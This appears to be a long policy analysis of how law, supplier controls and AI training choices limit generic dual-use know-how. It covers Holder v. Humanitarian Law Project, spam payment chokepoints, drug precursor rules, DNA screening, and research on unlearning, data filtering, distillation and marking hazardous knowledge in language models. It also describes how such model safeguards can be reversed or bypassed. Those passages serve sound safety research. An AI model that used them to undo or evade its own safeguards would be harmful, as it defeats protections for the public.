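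The Humanitarian Law Project, an American group, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which the United States had designated a foreign terrorist organization, how to settle disputes peacefully under international law and petition the United Nations for relief. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could forbid such teaching, even though the skills were lawful and the teachers wanted to reduce violence.

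Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that peaceful help can free up resources that a group then spends on attacks. He added that it can lend the group legitimacy, which makes it easier to recruit members and raise money, and that it can strain relations with allies who are fighting the group. A group might also misuse the training, for example by negotiating to gain time while it prepares to fight. The majority gave considerable weight to the judgement of Congress and the State Department that any contribution to these groups helps their violence.

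Justia's *Material Support of Terrorist Organizations* explains that the ruling concerns only speech made to a listed group, under its direction or in coordination with it, so people can still defend the group independently. The statute defines training as teaching a specific skill "as opposed to general knowledge", and the majority thought that using international law to resolve disputes was clearly a specific skill. "Specific" here means only that the teaching is practical, whether or not it is dangerous, so the statute covers many skills that any charity or town council might use.

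The best legal argument for controlling generic help is that it frees resources. If volunteers do 200 hours of a group's paperwork, its members have 200 more hours for other work, whatever the paperwork was about. The same reasoning would apply to the manager in Moscow who had Claude compare prices and draft tenders.

In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer agreed that money, food or even computer training could free resources in this way, but saw no obvious way that lessons in petitioning the UN would. A group that learns to petition may do something it wouldn't otherwise have done. He also thought that the argument from legitimacy had no natural limit, because independent praise, which is legal, also lends legitimacy. According to EBSCO's summary of the case, he wanted the government to give specific evidence of harm "rather than general assertion". For speech of this kind, he would have required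 proof that the teachers knew or intended that their help would further the group's terrorism. Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor joined him.

Breyer seems right that the effect of teaching a group depends on the skill. Help that replaces work the group would have done anyway frees its time, but help that leads it to take up something peaceful may not. The majority's rule is easier to apply because nobody has to tell these cases apart, but some of the teaching it prevents might have reduced violence. A list also has no effect on anyone who isn't on it, such as an individual poisoner or a new group.

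### Punishing the generic act

A few laws come close to punishing a generic act, such as avoiding detection, on its own. In the United States, banks must report large cash transactions, and 31 U.S.C. 5324 makes it a crime, called structuring, to arrange transactions to avoid such a report. Prosecutors have to prove that the customer meant to avoid the report, but not that the money came from crime. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court also made them prove that the customer knew structuring was illegal, partly because people can have innocent reasons for avoiding a report. Congress removed that requirement later the same year.

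Honest businesses that handle a lot of cash suffered as a result. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of the tax authorities' seizures for structuring and found that about nine in ten involved money from legal sources. In 2019 Congress limited these seizures to money that came from an illegal source or was structured to hide another crime, though structuring itself remains an offence.

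Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information "likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism, and prosecutors don't have to prove a terrorist purpose. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such material online and raised the maximum sentence from 10 to 15 years.

In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that section 58 covers only information which by its nature is designed to give practical help to terrorists. Read literally, the section would also cover a bus timetable, but the court held that Parliament couldn't have meant to criminalise information that many people use for everyday purposes. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and the 2019 changes made clear that journalism and academic research can count as one, though researchers may still have to explain themselves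 to the police.

The UK has also legislated on equipment. In 2023 the Home Office consulted on new offences of making, supplying or possessing articles for use in serious crime. It considered two versions, one covering any such article and one covering only those on a list. The broader version could have covered vans and phones. A first bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025 adopted the narrower version. Its list includes pill presses, hidden compartments in vehicles and templates for 3D-printed firearm parts. Possessing a listed article is an offence only if the circumstances give reason to suspect that someone will use it in a serious crime.

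In all three cases, lawmakers or judges narrowed a broad rule by tying it to something more specific. Congress required a link to other crime before the tax authorities could seize money, the Lords limited section 58 to information designed to help terrorists, and Parliament chose a list of articles. The Wassenaar countries similarly narrowed the rule on intrusion software. These four examples suggest, but don't prove, that generic acts are poor targets for a law unless it also specifies an object or a purpose.

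### What a model can see

A court can take months to hear evidence about an event that is already over, while a language model has to answer within seconds, usually before anyone has done harm and without knowing who is asking.

| Test | What a court can use | What a model usually has |
|---|---|---|
| **Content** | Official lists and expert witnesses | The request and its own draft answer |
| **Intent or knowledge** | Messages, witnesses, past conduct | Whatever the user has written |
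| **Recipient** | Proof of identity | An account the developer may not have verified |
| **Generic act** | The act and evidence of its purpose | The request for help, seldom the purpose |

Content is the easiest of these to judge from a request. The "required" test also suggests how to treat debugging. If a user names a dangerous process and asks why it fails, the answer may be what gets the process to work, so it could count as the decisive part. If the user names no process, the answer isn't responsible for any controlled capability. The chemistry system built by Shao and colleagues similarly judges the action and the compound separately. Experts would still need to specify the dangerous capabilities, and a model could easily misjudge which piece of advice is decisive.

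A knowledge test like branch (B) suits a conversation better than a book. The publisher of the killers' manual sold it to 13,000 strangers, while a model writes each answer for one user and can consider what that user has said. Once someone reveals a violent plan, later help with suppliers or schedules is help with that plan, even if it would be harmless in another conversation. The Fourth Circuit's point about timing also applies, so giving such help is a mistake only after the user has revealed the plan.

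The obvious weakness is that people don't have to reveal their plans. Arthur's student was an informant whose job was to make his purpose clear, and a careful criminal would hide it. A model that tries to infer hidden intent will face Volokh's problem of guessing at motives, with less evidence than a jury has.

A model can't apply a recipient test on its own, because anyone can claim to work at a hospital, so the developer would have to vet users first. A rule against generic acts would be simple to apply, since a model can recognise a request for help with scaling up, but it would block everyone who asks, including the brewer.

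These legal tests help identify what evidence matters, but a developer has to decide for itself how much evidence is enough. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because they can send people to prison. A refusal usually harms an innocent person much less, so the value ratio from the first section is a better guide. If the average harm prevented by refusing a malicious request is 5,000 times the average value of answering an innocent one, 1 to 5,000 odds of malice are enough to justify a refusal. If the harm is only twice that value, the odds have to be above 1 to 2, which is a probability of one third. Developers are free to use such low thresholds because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. Users of an overcautious model therefore can't ask a court to strike down its rules, as Arthur asked the Fourth Circuit to do.

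Only harm that a refusal would prevent counts, so it matters here too whether the recipient could have learned the same things elsewhere. The majority in Arthur's case assumed the recipient couldn't have. If a malicious user could get the same price comparison from a search engine in ten minutes, refusing to provide it prevents almost no harm, even if the user's plan is terrible.

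## Does it work better to control materials and services than knowledge?

A search engine can often supply an explanation that a model refuses to give, but it can't deliver a chemical or open a bank account. Cornish expected different crimes to depend on some of the same services, and a government can act on such a service without restricting explanations. Researchers have measured how well this approach works against spam and illegal drugs.

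### The banks behind spam

Much spam is advertising, and it pays only if somebody buys the goods. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced these sales from the link in the e-mail to the delivery of the goods. Between August and October 2010 they collected almost a billion web links from spam and identified the sites that sold medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software. They attempted 120 purchases from these sites and could identify the seller's bank for the 76 that were authorised.

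Most spammers don't run the shops they advertise. They earn a commission from "affiliate programmes", which take the payments and arrange delivery, so dozens of shops that look unrelated may belong to the same programme. The researchers' 76 purchases went through only 13 banks, and three banks served the shops behind over 95% of the spam. The 95% is a share of spam e-mail, not sales, because the researchers couldn't see what other customers bought. It also assumes that all the shops in a programme use the same bank, which was true in their purchases with two exceptions.

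Other parts of the trade were concentrated too. A single registrar, a company that sells web addresses, had registered almost 40% of the advertised ones. But Levchenko and colleagues point out that a supplier's market share doesn't show how much its loss would hurt. The damage to a seller is roughly:

damage = price of a replacement + revenue lost while finding one

A new web address could cost less than a dollar, but the team found no card payment provider willing to open an account for this kind of business in under five days. A shop that takes $10,000 a day would lose about $400 if it went without an address for an hour, and $50,000 if it went without a bank for five days. Banks that accept risky merchants also commonly hold back 10% of revenue for at least 90 days, so the shop could forfeit another $90,000.

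The researchers kept buying for four more months. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but almost always to another bank in the same small group, and only one new bank appeared. This is good evidence that few banks would take such customers, but it doesn't show what would happen if those banks stopped taking them.

### What happened when sellers lost their accounts

Soon afterwards, companies whose products the shops were copying began to complain to the card networks. A company made a test purchase, the network identified the seller's bank, and the bank had to act or risk a fine. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) measured the results in *Priceless*. Over two years they attempted 676 orders from 40 programmes selling medicines or software, and completed 429. They also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a few cases, the account named in the complaint disappeared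 within 30 days.

The table shows what happened the next time the team tried to buy from a programme that had stopped using an account. The percentages combine the study's finer categories.

| Next purchase | After no complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| **Same bank** | 36% | 10% |
| **Different bank** | 45% | 69% |
| **No later purchase succeeded** | 18% | 21% |

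Complaints clearly forced programmes to change banks, but the share that seemed to stop selling was about the same with or without complaints. Among software sellers, complaints came with more apparent closures, as no later purchase succeeded after 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 without. Among pharmacies, complaints came with slightly fewer apparent closures (4 of 32, compared with 26 of 141). Both differences could easily be due to chance.

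The table understates the damage, because even a programme that finds another bank loses sales during the move and may forfeit over a million dollars in held-back revenue. For software, the strongest evidence comes from the sellers. In late November 2011 one programme told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and it was closing until it found another. Soon afterwards a forum member wrote, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed", where "OEM" is the trade's name for this kind of software. The complaints weren't the only cause of the closures, because one of the sellers' few banks had also collapsed that month in an unrelated crisis.

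McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked so well because one manufacturer pursued every programme and complained again whenever any of them opened a new account. Nobody pursued the pharmacies as thoroughly, and most of them kept trading. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that cutting off payments also hampered services that knock websites offline for a fee, so the approach isn't limited to counterfeit goods.

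None of this required restricting knowledge of how to run an online shop. Honest shops were also at little risk, because a manufacturer knows which sellers it has authorised and a test purchase links the bank account to the offending seller. However, this control only works against crimes with paying customers.

### A drug market that recovered within months

A precursor is a chemical that becomes part of a finished drug. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine precursors, mainly by closing a company that was diverting them from lawful trade. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Related hospital admissions fell by half, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

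The price returned to normal within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests had almost returned to normal within 18 months. Even so, a temporary shortage can prevent a lot of harm. If admissions fell by half and then rose steadily back to normal over 18 months, the total reduction would equal four and a half months of ordinary admissions.

Regulating drug precursors was one of the more successful attempts to control materials. In *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 of the interventions effective.

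| What the intervention targeted | Number | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies diverting chemicals** | 2 | 2 |
| **Wholesale trade** | 10 | 5 |
| **Retail sales** | 25 | 7 |

A count like this treats a brief local effect and a large national one as equal, but the pattern makes sense because large producers don't buy their ingredients from a pharmacy. Some of the retail successes also look weaker on closer examination. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states limited sales of cold medicines that people could turn into methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared states before and after their laws began. They estimate that the laws cut the number of drug laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%, but they found no rise in price or fall in use.

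The most likely explanation is that drugs from elsewhere replaced the lost supply. One study in the review estimates that imports from Mexico offset 62% to 83% of the price rise that such controls would otherwise have caused. Dobkin and colleagues still count the loss of the laboratories as a success because the laboratories produce toxic waste and endanger people living nearby.

Displacement can also change who runs a trade. The Czech Republic had many small methamphetamine producers when it tightened its precursor rules in 2009. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found no clear benefit to public health, but found that organised crime became more involved. Small producers who can't get ingredients may give up, leaving their market to criminal groups with contacts abroad.

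The effects of controls on chemicals for cocaine and heroin seem to have lasted longer. Giommoni and colleagues report that they lasted from one year to at least seven, compared with four months to two years for methamphetamine. They suggest that methamphetamine producers can move more easily and have more substitute ingredients. But the newest intervention in their review dates from 2010, and none of the studies covers fentanyl. Midgette and Reuter (2024) list the wide range of substitute precursors among the reasons synthetic drugs are harder to police than plant-based ones, so the older successes may be a poor guide to today's market.

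### Ingredients for explosives

The EU applies similar controls to ingredients for home-made explosives, some of which also have household and farm uses. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, bars the general public from buying listed chemicals above set concentrations, although member countries may license some purchases. Businesses can buy them, but the seller must check who the customer is and whether the purchase fits the customer's trade. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

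The European Commission had until February 2026 to evaluate the regulation. That is harder than studying drug rules, because home-made bombs have no street price and attacks are rare. Suppose a country would average two attacks a year without the rule and one with it. If attacks happen independently, the country would have at most one attack in about 41% of years even without the rule, so one such year is very weak evidence that the rule works. A rise in suspicious-transaction reports could also mean either more plots or more attentive shopkeepers.

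These rules can work even when people know how to make explosives. The Norwegian bomb-builder learned from the internet but still had to obtain the materials. Checking purchases gives the authorities a chance to notice such a person, which a ban on instructions would not.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it to specification. A company that screens its orders checks both whether the requested sequence could be dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, whereas a language model can seldom check both.

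*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a review for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the path to a deliberate biological attack into a planning phase and a physical phase, and lists possible controls at each step. In the planning phase, attackers and honest scientists need much the same information, much of which is already in scientific papers, laboratory guides and videos. The physical phase begins with getting materials, so a check on materials fits there. Batalis recommends controls at several steps, with safeguards on AI models as only one of them.

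In the United States, the legal basis for screening DNA orders is weak. A 2023 executive order and a framework that followed it asked DNA companies to attest that they screen orders, but only for federally funded research. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in May 2025 he told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework. Limiting the rules to federally funded research leaves a large gap, since privately funded work can be just as dangerous. A broader rule is possible. The US programme for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins requires everyone who holds or transfers them to register, whoever pays for the work.

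The policy debate was still open in August 2026. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports on a RAND study that recommends nine measures, including disrupting access to materials and managing access to information. RAND wants the measures to reinforce one another so that none has to stop every attack on its own.

There is also no study of DNA screening comparable to the spam or drug studies. A company can count the orders it refuses, but it can't easily learn how many of those customers meant harm, or how many others never placed an order because they expected a check. The case for screening therefore rests mostly on how well it fits the conditions that mattered in the other trades.

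### When controlling a supplier works

Controlling materials can work well even if getting them is much easier than the laboratory work, as many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought. Perfect help adds little to a step that people already complete 90% of the time, but a control that cuts the 90% to 9% makes the whole task a tenth as likely to succeed, however hard the other steps are.

Whether it stays hard depends mainly on substitutes. A simple approximation is:

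net loss of supply = share removed × share that nobody replaces

If a control removes 95% of a supply but other sources replace four fifths of that, the net loss is 19%. Removing 40% of a supply that nobody can replace cuts about twice as much. A control is cheaper to run when there are few suppliers to watch, but that doesn't make its effect last. Spammers could easily replace the registrar with 40% of the spam addresses, but not the banks.

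The authorities also have to recognise lawful buyers. A supplier has an advantage over an AI developer because it has fewer customers and knows more about each one. Suppose a chemical has 2,000 business customers, two of whom divert it. A check that catches 90% of diverters and wrongly flags 1% of honest firms would flag about 22 firms in total. Most would be innocent, but an inspector could visit all of them. The same error rates produced about 100,000 false alarms in the earlier example of requests to a language model.

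Controlling a supplier tends to work when there are few suppliers, the substitutes are poor and the supplier can tell lawful buyers from others. The software campaign suggests that persistence also matters, because the main effect of closing one account and then stopping is that sellers start to keep a spare.

### Which generic steps have a supplier

The four generic steps meet these conditions to very different degrees.

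| Step | Few suppliers | Poor substitutes | Recognisable lawful buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acquisition** | For some items | For some items | Often |
| **Scaling** | For some equipment | Sometimes | Often |
| **Avoiding detection** | For a few services | Sometimes | Seldom |
| **Debugging** | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |

Controls suit acquisition best, but they are practical only for specific things, such as one chemical or a kind of DNA order, because nobody could control buying supplies in general. Dangerous tasks overlap least in the specific things they require, so a control on one item usually protects against only a few tasks. Payment services are an exception, because many crimes for profit need them.

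Scaling often requires large equipment, which is expensive and hard to hide, and export controls already cover some of it. Second-hand sales weaken such controls. Our brewer bought her tank at an auction, where the maker couldn't choose the buyer. Avoiding detection depends mostly on how people behave, so controlling sales does little to prevent it. When it does depend on a service, such as a bank account in someone else's name, the bank can check its customers, but many people have innocent reasons for wanting privacy.

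Debugging is the hardest to control in this way, because its only supplier is the adviser. The adviser used to be a colleague, a consultant or a more experienced member of the group, and is now often an AI model. Although only a few companies make the most capable models, AI advice is easy to replace for most questions, like the web addresses in the spam trade. A user who gets a refusal can try another model within minutes or look in a textbook. AI advice is hard to replace, like the spammers' banks, only where one model is much better than everything else available, as may be true in some areas of research biology. Even then, the developer can't identify lawful users by their questions.

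GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (August 2026) proposes supplying that missing information by requiring laboratories to show that they meet biosafety standards before they can use AI models with high-risk biological abilities. The adviser would then be more like a chemical wholesaler, who knows which customers have a licence. The requirement would not affect a request to debug a process that has no obvious connection with biology.

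Controls on materials can also limit debugging indirectly, because most physical experiments use something up. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, a purchase limit that cuts someone from five attempts to two lowers their chance of succeeding at least once from 67% to 36%, even if they have excellent advice. Each new order also gives a supplier another chance to notice them. A failed attempt with software uses up almost nothing, so neither effect applies there, which is another reason to expect material controls to do more against weapons than against computer intrusions.

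### What lawful buyers pay

Controls on materials inconvenience ordinary buyers too. The US cold-medicine laws limited how much people could buy, and most states made buyers show identification. Our brewer would lose only a few minutes when she had a cold, but those minutes add up over millions of customers, and the benefit was fewer laboratories rather than less drug use. Some states also required, or considered requiring, a prescription, which can mean a doctor's appointment.

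Registration and licences burden small laboratories more than large ones. GovAI worries about under-resourced laboratories and hobbyists who work at the margins of normal safety rules, usually without meaning harm. Tracking dangerous materials would help protect them and their neighbours from accidents, which restricting explanations wouldn't do. But if certification is too expensive, some will lose access to work they could have done safely.

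Lawful buyers who are refused a sale can usually respond by showing a licence or explaining their business to someone who can check it. Restrictions on information are harder to limit to the people they are meant to stop. Steph Guerra, the RAND study's lead author, told Owens that most biological data is open because people use it "for discovery and saving lives", and suggested tiered access for the datasets most open to misuse. A scientist who is shut out of such a dataset may never learn what was in it, and so can't judge how much the restriction harmed their work.

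## Can generic know-how be left out of a model's training?

An AI developer can choose much of what its model learns. A model that never learned a dangerous subject could reveal little about it, even if someone got past its classifiers. Researchers have had real success in removing facts this way. Skills such as debugging are much harder to remove, because a model can learn them from texts on almost any subject.

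A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict each next token, or fragment of text, in a vast collection of documents. Before pretraining, a developer can filter out whole documents or hide individual tokens. Afterwards, the developer can try "unlearning", further training meant to damage the model's knowledge of one subject.

### Unlearning and the WMDP benchmark

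Much of this research relies on *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a test of about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. To avoid publishing a guide to weapons, the team wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as an earlier stage of the same research. About a tenth of the chemistry questions concern getting materials, but most of the test covers particular technical fields. Li and colleagues point out that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine the facts into the steps needed for a weapon. In Ryle's terms, the test measures "knowing that" much better than "knowing how".

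One unlearning method acts on the model's internal activity. When the model processes text about a hazardous subject, the training pushes this activity towards what it would be if someone had told the model it was a novice, while keeping the activity on ordinary text where it was. A later version, called RMU, pushes the activity on hazardous text in a random direction instead.

In a model with 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), the method cut the biology score from 76% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 73% to 69%. But in a smaller model the method also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. Li and colleagues didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's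 general abilities.

Unlearning can also be shallow. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in a brief on biological safeguards that people may be able to reverse it with modest effort. A model may also infer the missing knowledge from related information it retains.

### Leaving out documents

Filtering avoids some of these problems because the model never learns the material. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered text. Another model first extracted key terms from about 24,000 papers related to biological threats. A classifier then determined whether to remove each training document that contained at least two of these terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and skipped the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

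The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword list caught, about 8% of the main training text. In the final phase of training, the keyword list alone removed 9.4% of documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 5%. The classifier therefore classified nearly half of the documents the keywords caught as harmless.

The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the WMDP biology test, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to teach the models the missing subject, the filtering remained effective through up to 300 million tokens of training on related papers, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't very much, and that someone able to start such training could probably continue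 it. They think collecting good training material would be harder.

### Leaving out tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence is a problem. But models can learn from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from the French phrases scattered through them. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore tried filtering individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

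The models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology. A small classifier labelled each token as medical or not. The researchers then either let the model read the medical tokens without training it to predict them, or replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was about 1/7,000 of the original amount when they replaced tokens and about 1/30 when they filtered documents. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models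 in biology and no worse in more distant subjects.

Restoring the token-filtered model's ability took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU. Restoring the document-filtered model's ability took only 1.5 times as much, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The two teams used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, so it isn't clear how much more durable document filtering is than unlearning. Token filtering looks clearly more durable than unlearning, at least in these small models.

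### Do the filters remove facts or skill?

These filters all look for text on a particular subject. Rathi and Radford say their classifier looks for medical knowledge, which is only a proxy for whatever makes a model better at medicine. Some text may improve a model's medical ability without containing any medicine, and such a filter would miss it. Rathi and Radford also think filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information.

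O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use the missing facts when given them. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the relevant abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. So the filter had removed facts but left the ability to read and apply them.

O'Brien and colleagues note that the model may add little if the user can find and read the right page. This is a fair point about facts, but some users still need help after finding the page, as staff at the Soviet plant in Kazakhstan did with their protocols. The questions were also meant to be easy for a non-expert who had the abstract, so they tested reading more than troubleshooting. A better test would give filtered and unfiltered models the same background documents on a harmless subject, then ask both why an experiment had failed. If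 they did equally well, the filter would have left troubleshooting skill intact.

Filtering can still make a model worse at debugging in a particular field, because diagnosis needs facts as well as method. Someone who knows how to isolate a fault but has never heard of bacteria will struggle to explain a sour batch of beer. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, an error that would make it unreliable for medical diagnosis. So a filter aimed at a dangerous object may make the model worse at applying generic steps to that object, while leaving it able to apply them to everything else. This is close to what a safeguard should do, as long as the user can't supply the missing facts.

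### How closely hazardous knowledge follows general ability

If dangerous knowledge always came with general ability, no filter could separate them. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 12 general tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then used a rank correlation to compare the models' order on this score with their order on WMDP. A rank correlation is 1 when two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

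The correlations were 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for computer security. Ren and colleagues print them as negative because they reversed the scoring so that models with less knowledge of hazards counted as safer. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, July 2026) reports scores for five models before any safeguard is added. The models' order on the WMDP biology questions almost matches their order on a set of MMLU questions (rank correlation 0.9). This is only weak support, because five models are very few and some of the MMLU questions are also about biology.

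Part of the correlation may come from skill at taking tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A more capable model may be better at spotting such clues even if it knows no more about weapons.

The correlations also come from models trained on similar kinds of text. Larger models learn more of everything, including hazardous facts, but that doesn't mean general ability depends on those facts. The filtering experiments are better evidence, since they removed much of one subject from the training data and left scores on unrelated subjects almost unchanged. Hazardous facts can therefore largely be separated from general ability, but the experiments don't show that troubleshooting or planning can be.

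### Where models learn procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple math problems.

For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For the mathematics problems, the influential documents rarely contained the answer but tended to show how to do that kind of calculation, in a formula or code. A document that helped with one problem often helped with others of the same type. The models also seemed to depend less on any single document when reasoning than when recalling a fact.

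The study tested school mathematics, not laboratory work, and 5 million documents are a small sample of what such models are trained on. The method also estimates a document's influence without retraining the model to check. Still, the result makes sense. Repair manuals, programming forums and home brewers' complaints all show people finding out why something failed, so a model can learn the skill from many sources.

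Suppose 50 documents in a training set contain a certain dangerous fact, and 300,000 show someone troubleshooting. A filter that removes 95% of each leaves two or three documents with the fact, which may be too few for the model to learn it. The filter also removes 285,000 troubleshooting documents, nearly all of them harmless, but the remaining 15,000 are probably enough for the model to learn the skill. To remove the skill, the developer would have to keep deleting documents until the model was useless for ordinary repairs.

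O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar limit. They compared their success with other teams' attempts to make models safer by filtering out toxic text, which sometimes made the models less robust to misuse. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text, but not for broad tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Generic know-how isn't a tendency, but it too seems to be spread throughout the training text, which would make it hard to filter. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a worrying ability can emerge from a combination of data that all looks harmless.

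### Learning from another model's answers

A model can also gain skills from another model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". This is a standard way to make cheaper models, but companies can also use it to copy a competitor's work without permission.

Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 describes several such campaigns against Claude, which mostly targeted programming, reasoning and the ability to carry out long tasks. In its own research, the company found that a student model trained on a leading model's outputs can help people achieve dangerous capabilities, including in biology and hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic's explanation is that general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task, so a student that learns it also improves in fields the copying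 didn't target.

If this is right, filtering the copied exchanges for dangerous subjects would do little to prevent the effect. The finding is also some of the most direct evidence that a generic ability can make a model more dangerous without new facts about weapons. The student may already have read those facts in pretraining and lacked only the skill to use them, though this is a guess. Anthropic states the finding in one sentence, without a method or figures, and has a commercial interest in discouraging people from copying its models. Outsiders can't tell how large the effect is, or whether it would still occur if the student's pretraining text had been carefully filtered.

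Another proposed safeguard is distillation, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as an experimental way to limit a model's abilities. For example, a distilled model might be good at medical diagnosis but lack the knowledge needed for weapons. The Forum says it is unclear how well this would stop the model from reconstructing what was left out. Anthropic's finding adds to the doubt, because a model that is good at diagnosis has to reason well about causes, and that ability is useful for other tasks.

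### Keeping the knowledge but marking it

Lee and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't try to make models ignorant of dual-use subjects. They think a model refuses more precisely if it knows the answers it has to withhold. Their two-stage method starts with a finished model.

In the first stage, the model reads 5,000 biology papers from the WMDP collection, along with ordinary text. A program scores how hazardous each sentence sounds and puts a special marker before those that score above a threshold, which are about 40% of the sentences in the papers. In the second stage, the model practises on questions about hazardous biology. It learns to give the hazardous answer when the marker is present and to refuse the same question when it is absent. The developer never adds the marker when serving the public, so the model should refuse.

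On a model with 14 billion parameters, this cut the share of correct answers to the WMDP biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, while the MMLU average fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training cut the WMDP score to 1.9% but also lowered the MMLU average to 47.9%. With RMU, the WMDP score was 22.9% and the MMLU average was 72.7%. Guessing alone would score 25% on WMDP, so RMU's 22.9% doesn't indicate remaining knowledge, though Lee and colleagues count the marked model's lower score as an advantage over RMU. The marked model scores below chance because it refuses many questions.

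The team also had the models write their own answers instead of choosing from options, which is a fairer comparison. The virology questions in the table come from MMLU and are harmless but close to the hazardous subject.

| | Hazardous questions refused | Hazardous questions answered with usable detail | Virology questions answered correctly | Virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0% |
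| **Refusal training** | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| **Unlearning (RMU)** | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0% |
| **Marking** | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |

Marking kept more useful virology than either alternative, but it let through about twice as much usable hazardous detail as refusal training. It also refused almost a third of the harmless virology questions, which would still frustrate a student. RMU rarely refused and mostly gave wrong answers, though some of these contained usable detail.

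Lee and colleagues tested whether knowledge makes refusals more precise by varying the share of hazardous answers in the second stage that were correct, from 30% to 100%, and keeping everything else the same. The models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 training runs. This is moderate support, because the team randomised the correctness of the answers and not the knowledge itself. Wrong answers could have harmed the refusals in some other way, for example by making the training less consistent.

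Rathi and Radford seem to have found the opposite. After training to refuse medical questions, their token-filtered model refused about twice as many as an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. However, it only had to distinguish medicine from everyday tasks, which a model can do by detecting that a subject is unfamiliar. Filtered models did worse at telling texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease. The two results are compatible if a model with little knowledge of a forbidden subject can recognise it but needs more knowledge to make fine distinctions within it. Most of the difficult cases for generic steps require such distinctions.

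The main drawback of marking is that the dangerous knowledge stays in the model. Lee and colleagues assume the developer keeps the model on its own servers, and they say a model anyone can download would need other defences as well. Filtering is therefore the better choice for downloadable models. Lee and colleagues didn't compare marking with filtering before pretraining, so their results don't show which approach is better for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

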